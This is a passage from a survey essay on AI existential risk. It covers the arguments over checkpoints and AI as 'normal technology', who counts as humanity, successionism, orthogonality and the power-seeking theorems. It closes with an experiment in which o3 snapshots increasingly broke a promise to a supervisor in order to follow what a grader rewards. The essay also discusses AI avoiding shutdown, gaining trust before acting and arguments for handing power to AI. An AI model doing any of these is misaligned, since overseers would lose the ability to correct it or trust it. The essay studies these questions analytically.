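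In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after humanity had passed several checkpoints, and people could stop at each one. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence would be of little use. A system better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could acquire money, break into military networks and store copies of itself around the world before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision to build superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities have often surprised developers, and none of the leading companies joined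 the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed.

Sceptics have reasonable answers to both points. The first relies heavily on defining superintelligence as surpassing people at everything relevant, which implies that it can get past any barrier they think of. Real systems may be dangerous for a long time before they are unstoppable. The letter asked for a voluntary pause, and companies that ignored it may still comply with a legal requirement.

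The argument has a different weakness. It supports only the conclusion that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. MIRI agrees with that, which is why it asks governments to halt development. The argument is reassuring only if people will also act in time, and competition between companies and states makes that uncertain.

### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the ordinary ways in which organisations adopt and regulate technology create checkpoints, so nobody has to recognise a single decisive moment. They still allow for AI to change a great deal, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

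Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly, but products need testing in real conditions, and organisations have to change how they work. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are too dangerous to learn from at that speed. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades.

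The slow pace matters for safety because it gives people time to notice faults. Bostrom imagined an AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor instead imagine a simpler robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They would rather limit AI systems' power than rely on giving them the right goals. Their methods include audits, constant monitoring, automatic shutdown when something goes wrong, and restrictions on what each system can access.

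They also think that markets and regulators will often punish carelessness. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. But they admit that social media is a less encouraging precedent, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

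Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power, which would worsen the dangers they consider more likely.

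The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the least cautious users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The users who matter most in the group's forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies can use their newest models immediately.

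The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. It argues that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, so the difference between speculative risks and others is one of degree. In early 2020, some people considered a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for because it was not yet certain that COVID-19 would spread everywhere. The group concludes that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe.

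The comparison with COVID-19 is a good answer to anyone who would ignore speculative risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend research on them and defences that would help in any case. A more serious problem with their paperclip robot example is that gradual adoption would expose an AI that misbehaved openly, but might not expose one that behaved well until people trusted it, which is the case that worries Carlsmith. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception a "mere engineering problem" because developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces in a race may be the users most willing to adopt AI without first building trust in it slowly.

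Their optimism about control also depends partly on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it were, it might talk its overseers into giving it more power. They made a similar prediction about forecasting political events. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes both predictions as either falsified or soon to be.

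Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position on risk in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. It argues that slow adoption should make changes in employment gradual but doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Protection depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience to restrictions on powerful models, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To build resilience, governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws.

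Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. They don't think it can do open-ended research yet, but they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. Even so, they hold that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, believes superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The other wants to protect existing institutions from change. If AI designs drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, the first group tends to overlook the trials and the second tends to treat them as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

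Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay already compared AI with electricity, so their belief that AI will be transformative isn't new. The larger change is in how much they think society has to do. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 article calls for "dramatic institutional change" and describes resilience as the most neglected defence. This position is more realistic but less reassuring, because if safety depends on institutions that need serious reform, sceptics can no longer cite those institutions as a reason to expect things to go well.

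### The charge of self-interest

Some critics suspect that AI companies encourage fear of extinction because the fear benefits them. The subject returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

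Ball accepts that both men were sincere, but he objects that talk of extinction obscures problems such as fraud and deepfakes. He argues that it even serves as a kind of advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He also says it shifts responsibility, because a company whose AI has "gone rogue" sounds less culpable than one that failed to secure its systems. In a second article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe it.

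Swoboda and colleagues had already answered the general charge that AI companies exaggerate the risks of their products. Industries with something to hide usually play down such risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. Exaggerating them would be an odd strategy because it invites regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which looks more like an attempt to suppress discussion of the risks than to promote it. Many academics with nothing to sell also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

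These replies work against the idea of a deliberate marketing campaign, but less well against Ball's more careful version, which doesn't require anyone to lie. Resignations like Coxon's can show conviction without showing that it is correct. People who believe AI will change everything are more likely to work for AI companies, and colleagues who share a belief may reinforce it in one another. A company might also gain from talk of distant dangers while resisting rules about present ones.

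The sceptics' motives can also be questioned. When Nick Clegg argued that current problems deserve our full attention, he was president of global affairs at Meta, which develops AI and has an interest in avoiding strict regulation. Anyone who rejects warnings about AI solely because the speaker has a financial interest would have to reject Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only that person's word to rely on. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence for or against the danger. Ball is therefore right to ask how Hubinger arrived at 10%, since a number given without reasoning is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who gives it. Arguments such as Carlsmith's are different because other people can examine each premise. Carlsmith's argument fails if training reliably produces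 AI that doesn't seek power, and whether training does so doesn't depend on his honesty or on a company's wish to impress investors.

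## Who counts as "humanity", and whether a changed humanity has survived

People could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Suppose the last biological humans die, but AI systems remain that hold human memories and carry on human arts and sciences. One person might call this the end of humanity and another its next stage, because they disagree about what "humanity" refers to or about what made it worth preserving. Believers and sceptics who argue about whether AI will destroy humanity mostly assume that everyone would recognise the result.

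The existential and ontological framings differ here because the existential one is about how much value the future has lost, while the ontological one is about what has become of particular beings.

### Organisms or minds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli argues that researchers define existential risk as a risk to "us" without saying what we are. Sauchelli points out that Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* by treating "us" as a biological species, while his formal definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. Greaves isn't troubled that our descendants might evolve into another species. These researchers need a meaning of "us" broad enough to include such descendants but narrow enough to exclude an AI that kills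 everyone. That is difficult because the AI would also be intelligent and have begun on Earth.

Existing definitions only partly settle who counts as humanity. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that a dictionary defines the word as all living human beings taken together, while the scientific definition of "human" covers every member of the genus *Homo*. The scientific definition could include a species that evolved from ours, but neither definition includes a computer.

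Sauchelli considers two theories of what we are. One is animalism, the view that we are human organisms. An organism can persist while its parts are replaced, provided its internal organisation is continuous enough. Some animalists think an organism must be alive to persist, so a person ceases to exist at death. Others think a corpse is still one of us. On the second view, a planet covered in corpses would still contain some of us, so people who want humanity to survive must want more than our continued existence.

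On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves. If machines kept a body alive after its memories and experiences had gone for good, many people would say that the person no longer existed, although the organism did. If surgeons moved a brain into a new body and the person's memories and character went with it, many would say that the person had changed bodies. Supporters of the approach disagree about which mental states matter, how much of a person's mental life has to continue from one day to the next, and whether it has to stay in the same brain.

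Animalism implies that a non-biological AI could not be one of us, however wise or kind. Sauchelli considers a looser version that admits species suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, but it still excludes computers because they are not organisms.

The psychological approach can determine who counts as one of us only when combined with a theory of what minds need. If consciousness requires living tissue, a digital system could not be one of us, though a superintelligence built from the right biological material might be. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. If they are right, an AI with the right memories, plans and experiences might be one of us, only more intelligent.

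Both theories have uncomfortable results. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage forces people to replace everything except their nervous systems with artificial parts. These people think and remember as before, but even the looser animalism implies that humanity has died out, because the original organisms have not persisted. Few existential risk researchers would agree. On some versions of the psychological approach, an event that wiped everyone's memory would destroy us all, even if every body stayed healthy.

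Sauchelli does not choose between the theories, but thinks the psychological approach better fits what many researchers believe about survival. In Sauchelli's view, researchers who accept that approach should stop describing AI as a threat to us as members of *Homo sapiens*. Sauchelli doubts that any present kind of AI could be one of us, because it is unclear whether digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are.

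### When only AI remains

An animalist would say that humanity is extinct in the opening example, regardless of how good the machines' memories are or how the last people died.

A supporter of the psychological approach would first ask whether the machines are conscious. If they are not, they preserve human culture much as a library does. The supporter would then ask in what sense the machines hold human memories. An AI trained on diaries and films may know a great deal about people without remembering anyone's life as its own. An "upload", a working computer copy of a particular person's mind, has a much better claim to be that person. The opening example could therefore describe a future in which many individuals have survived or one in which none has.

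Humanity might survive even if no individual did. A newborn child belongs to humanity without continuing anyone's earlier life, and humanity has always survived through its children. If functionalism is true, conscious AI systems brought up in human culture might be successors in a similar way. The comparison is weaker if people did not choose the succession, or if the AI systems share little of what their makers cared about.

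Greaves instead judges successors by the value of the outcome, and adds in a footnote that they may not need to be sentient. An AI without feelings could replace humanity without causing an existential catastrophe if it went on to create many other beings with good lives. Those beings might have no connection with us except that we built the AI that made them. Conversely, humanity could survive according to the psychological approach and still suffer an existential catastrophe if its digital successors lived in permanent misery.

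According to Sauchelli, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli replies that this attachment should guide policy only if there is a good reason for it. It is fair to ask a government for such a reason if it would sacrifice other conscious beings for the sake of human bodies, but the requirement seems too strict for people who simply want their own kind to continue, since most of us care about our families without first proving that they deserve it.

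How humanity is replaced also matters. In one of Sauchelli's scenarios, AI systems try to save people from an environmental disaster and fail. It might then be better for the machines to survive than for nobody to, but accepting successors as a consolation is very different from choosing to be replaced by them.

### People who would welcome AI successors

Some prominent people in technology go further. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Google co-founder Larry Page calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". He has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist", meaning they favour one species without good reason. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, told a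 Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca.

Journalists have begun to call this view AI successionism. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines successionists as people who believe that AI could become morally superior to us, so it would be wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. They believe people should hand over the world to AI, even if humanity then goes extinct.

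The appeal to evolution is weak, because what evolves next need not be better than what it replaces. The charge of speciesism is more serious. If a digital mind can suffer and flourish as we do, the fact that it is digital is a poor reason to ignore its interests. But equal moral importance doesn't give anyone a right to replace others, just as one person may not kill another to make room for someone happier. A successionist therefore has to show that people would choose to be replaced, or that the gain would justify replacing them against their will.

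### Torres's objection

Torres opposes successionism but thinks the word hides a larger problem, which is that many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want a future that would lead to the end of our biological species. They reject it because they would rather become "posthuman" themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, than be displaced by AI built from scratch. Torres cites Altman, who has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits.

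Torres distinguishes creating posthumans from replacing everyone else, and supporters of a "coexistence view" want only the first. Torres considers coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans could use for other purposes. Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

This objection resembles the argument from instrumental convergence, with enhanced people in place of AI, and it also depends on what the powerful beings want. Rich societies support many people who produce nothing, and the first posthumans would presumably have parents and friends who had chosen to remain unenhanced. Those ties might weaken over centuries, so the danger is real, but Torres seems too confident that coexistence would fail.

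Torres also calls the whole outlook "pro-extinctionist", which makes sense if humanity is a biological species. A supporter of the psychological approach could reply that people who upload themselves have survived. But that reply doesn't apply to people who refuse to upload, who would be dead on either theory if posthumans let them die out.

### Hendrycks's objection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, regardless of who has it. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, explains the reasoning he fears. Digital minds may be cheaper to run than humans, quicker to multiply and easier to keep happy. He compares a billion humans who have deeply fulfilling lives with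 a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If, for illustration, each human life is worth 100 units of wellbeing and each AI life 0.01 units, the humans total 100 billion units and the AIs 1 trillion, so a total utilitarian would have to prefer the AIs.

This could happen without anyone attacking humanity. Hendrycks thinks people who reason this way might stand by while economic forces wear away human influence, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

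His alternative, eigenism, gives more weight to beings the more closely they are connected to whoever is judging. For a community, the value of an outcome is

S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the wellbeing of individual i, and the weight cᵢ is the share of the community's "pattern" that the individual carries, including its history, relationships and shared projects. In the version Hendrycks favours, individuals who carry the same piece of the pattern divide that piece's share among themselves. Suppose the pattern has ten equal pieces and every AI successor carries the same four. With N successors, each has a weight of 0.4/N. If each has wellbeing w, their total value is 0.4w, however many there are.

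This blocks the argument from sheer numbers but doesn't rule out AI successors. In the opening example, the machines would matter in proportion to how much of humanity's pattern they had kept, so AIs with no connection to human life would count for almost nothing. Hendrycks therefore distinguishes growth, which carries a pattern forward, from replacement, which overwrites it. He wants AIs to enter society only as fast as people can form real ties with them.

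Dividing the credit also creates a problem. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case in which a vast number of copies of one suffering person already exist. Eigenism implies that creating another 100 quadrillion copies is hardly bad, because the copies divide the same concern among themselves. This follows from the arithmetic above if w is negative. Hendrycks notes that eigenism does not have to penalise redundancy this way, but without the penalty, a large enough population of slightly connected AIs could again outweigh humanity.

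Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources), defend utilitarians, arguing that a utilitarian can oppose replacing humans with AIs because the AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. They add that a misaligned AI would be unlikely to maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wants happy AI successors has reason to solve alignment first. One commenter complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

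The commenters' replies weaken the claim that utilitarians would welcome the AI takeover Carlsmith describes. They don't fully answer Hendrycks, because their case for human survival depends on a forecast about whether digital minds would flourish. If someone could guarantee that they would, a strict total utilitarian would have no objection left. Remarks like Page's are only slight evidence that people at AI companies would act on that reasoning.

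### When an ontological loss is also an existential catastrophe

People can lose part of what makes them human without anything replacing them. Whether that is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value disappears and whether it ever comes back. A simplified form of Greaves's test makes this easier to see. Let L be the share of the future's value that humanity would lose if the change were permanent, and p the probability that it is permanent. If a temporary loss costs almost nothing when set against the whole future, the change is an existential catastrophe when

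p × L > α

where α is Greaves's threshold of 50% or 90%. A change that would destroy 60% of the future's value and has a 90% chance of being permanent scores 54%. It passes the lower threshold and fails the higher one.

Three cases show how much depends on the definition. In each of them people remain alive and comfortable.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Self-government permanently lost | Sense of purpose lost | Belief in being unique lost |
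|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | No | No | No |
| Extinction, near-extinction or severe loss of autonomy (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) | Only if people also lose meaningful choices in their own lives | No | No |
| Drastic, permanent loss of potential (Bostrom in 2013, Ord) | Yes, if self-government is a large part of that potential | Only if purpose is a large part of it and people cannot recover it | No |
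| p × L > α (simplified from Greaves) | Yes, if L is above α | Only if p and L are both high | No, because L is close to zero |

In the case of lost self-government, p is 1 by assumption, so the result depends only on L. For someone who values only welfare, L might be negative. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that are aligned, well tested and willing to change their values in response to moral argument. If such AIs would govern much better than people, a permanent handover could raise the expected value of the future.

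But a person who values only welfare still has reason to worry, because expected value covers the whole future and people who have permanently lost power cannot correct the AIs that rule them if those AIs later neglect them. A comfortable first century is limited evidence that the next thousand years will be comfortable too. L therefore depends partly on how confident anyone can be that the AIs will stay benevolent.

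It is harder to argue that loss of purpose, which Yampolskiy calls ikigai risk, passes the test. If wellbeing is just pleasant experience, contented people without a purpose have lost very little. If purpose is part of a good life, they have lost more, but they may still have friendship, beauty and love. Setting L at 90% implies that such a future would be worth only a tenth as much as one with purpose, and so would be nearly as bad as immediate extinction, a claim few people who worry about purpose would make.

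It is also doubtful that a loss of purpose would be permanent. People who still govern themselves could limit their use of AI or take up new pursuits, and their children might find purposes that their parents could not imagine. Ord considers defining humanity's potential as the value it could expect if it followed the best possible course. Under that definition, a free people without a purpose would keep its potential because it could still choose to recover. Greaves rejects the definition because, in many of the catastrophes she has in mind, nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. Her objection also applies to a loss of purpose, since a population that no longer wanted anything might never use its freedom to recover. The loss is most likely to be permanent if people have also lost self-government or the abilities they would need to build a different life.

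Hendrycks describes a related case, borrowed from Friedrich Nietzsche, of "Last Men" who are safe, satisfied and interchangeable. According to Eigenism, the problem with their society is its sameness. This is different from objecting that they lack purpose, because a nation devoted to a single cause could be both purposeful and uniform. But someone who accepts Hendrycks's formula would set L higher for a population of Last Men than a total utilitarian would.

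Losing the belief that humans are unique fails the test even if the loss is certain to be permanent. People who have watched machines think better than they do may never believe it again, but the belief itself is worth little compared with the whole human future, so L stays close to zero. Neither animalism nor the psychological approach makes the belief part of what we are, since an organism or a mind can change its opinion of itself and still be the same one. Losing the belief could become part of an existential catastrophe if it persuaded people to give up self-government for good, but the catastrophe would then be due to the loss of self-government.

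## Would advanced AI pursue goals that conflict with ours?

Whether AI would cause a catastrophe depends largely on what it tries to do. The argument that AI might take power relies on two claims about goals. The first, orthogonality, is that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that even a harmless-looking goal could lead such a system to seek power. Philosophers have raised theoretical objections to both claims. Researchers can also now test real models, whose goals, if they have any, come from training.

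### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that people could not control. But they deny that these two premises together establish an existential risk, because they think "intelligence" means something different in each.

An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, so an AI with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might pursue any goal, but it might be no threat outside its own field, just as a chess program can beat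 every human player but has no information about the world beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a far more capable version of AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. In the usual frightening story, it reasons that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. These thoughts already go beyond the board, so Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that it would have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

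In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts and still not change its goal. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and the only standard it has is the goal it already holds. An AI that wants paperclips, wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead, would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It would usually keep its goal. It would accept a new one if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy it otherwise, but it would still be choosing for the sake of paperclips. Häggström can think of no part of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

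This answers the charge of ambiguity, but only for a machine with a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence could not recognise that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also doubts whether people have final goals. If advanced AI had no stable final goals, we could learn much less about it from his argument.

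*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a different objection to the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning a goal doesn't by itself violate that requirement. This is a good point about rationality, but it is less reassuring about behaviour. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee when making plans that losing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it may still try to keep the goal.

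Objective moral truth might also keep an advanced AI's goals from conflicting with ours. Häggström notes that it would help only if such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and discovering them would motivate the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Even if every part were true, people might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might rebuild all available matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

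Müller and Cannon caution that they may have made a mistake, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage. Häggström argues only that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often prove this possibility and then write as if they had shown it to be likely. Showing that it is likely requires either a theory of what most goals have in common or evidence about the goals that training produces.

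### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a theory of the first kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

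Suppose an agent can either be shut down permanently or go to a junction that leads to two other end states. Its reward depends only on which end state it reaches. If the rewards of the three end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a one-in-three chance of being the highest, so shutdown is the best choice only one time in three. With 99 end states beyond the junction, shutdown would be the best choice one time in a hundred. The agent would usually avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes.

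Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards, of the best result the agent could get from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best plan starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

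The theorems don't depend on random rewards. Take any three different rewards, such as 3, 1 and 0, and assign them to A, B and C in all six possible ways. The 3 goes to A in two cases and to B or C in the other four, so most arrangements favour the junction. Turner and colleagues prove similar results for much larger environments. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second. In *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. A patient agent will therefore avoid being caught under most arrangements of rewards, even though most of those arrangements look nothing like the game's real scoring.

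The choice that gives more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route gives access to three end states and another to only two of them. The first route leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour unless the third end state is the best, so it is the right choice only one time in three.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their results apply to optimal agents that can see everything relevant about their situation, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work that includes these theorems, extends the theory to the behaviour that systems learn in practice. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligence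 would seek power.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear AI takeover need a much stronger claim than the one they usually defend. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone pursue so much that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a catastrophe, he argues, we have to expect AI that cares so little about people that it would accept their disempowerment to achieve its goals.

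A misaligned AI might not try to disempower humanity. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad therefore asks for evidence of *extreme* misalignment, and he argues that the theorems don't provide any. An AI that already wanted to take over would have good reason to avoid shutdown, but one that wanted to save whales might avoid it too, so an AI that avoids shutdown would not necessarily try to disempower humanity.

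He also doubts that counting outcomes is a sound way to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most arrangements of rewards would now lead the agent to enter Dreamland. In the example above, replacing A with ten slightly different versions of shutdown would raise the chance that some form of shutdown is best from one in three to five in six. If this worked, the danger would be easy to remove. If it wouldn't work because a sensible agent would value all ten versions about equally, then the number of outcomes doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do.

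Finally, Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone rearranged them. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and everything else less will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would lead it to do something else. Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which values training will produce. That is true, but developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

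Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random and asks what would follow. If someone names any two acts in a one-off decision, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more than two options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- The AI tends to favour acts whose results are more certain. In one illustration with three options, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
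- In many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.
- It tends to favour choices that allow more choices later.

The third bias, toward having more choices, resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. Gallow imagines a game in which the AI can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are many prizes, today's is unlikely to be the one it wants most, so it will probably wait. But an AI that prefers more choices does not necessarily prefer to stay alive. Suppose it can either stop playing and live, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette offers more possible choices, so an AI with random desires may well play. Eliminating humans might also leave the AI with fewer choices, because many of the decisions it would face come from dealing with other agents.

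Gallow adds that a "more likely" outcome can still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500 million more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. He concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false", with some "grains of truth".

Defenders can reasonably answer part of this objection by saying that many different plans could begin with the same step, even if no complete plan is likely. In the prize game, the AI probably won't want any particular later prize, but it will probably wait, because waiting is the first step towards all of them. If acquiring resources is similarly a first step towards most real goals, an AI could be likely to do it whatever its final aim. We can't determine whether it is from the mathematics, because that depends on what the AI would have to give up or risk to get the resources, and what else it cares about.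 Gallow therefore recommends studying what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at all.

### What training has produced so far

Flawed training can produce unintended behaviour. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He notes that these systems were very simple. He argues that broader training should correct many such mistakes, and that language models understand human morality well enough to recognise a badly specified goal. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

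That answer is evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested motivation more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers cannot tell them apart by watching an ordinary test.

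Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second set swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that followed the grader would break the promise more often after training on the first set, while one that followed the leadership would break it more often after training on the second.

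The researchers tested snapshots of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of training. This training was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The researchers ran about 300 trials for each result.

| Snapshot of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
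| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's written reasoning often included statements that it was choosing what the grader rewarded. It could identify what its developers preferred but did something else, so this ability did not protect anyone. Both sets of documents reduced how often the early snapshot broke promises, probably by drawing its attention to honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

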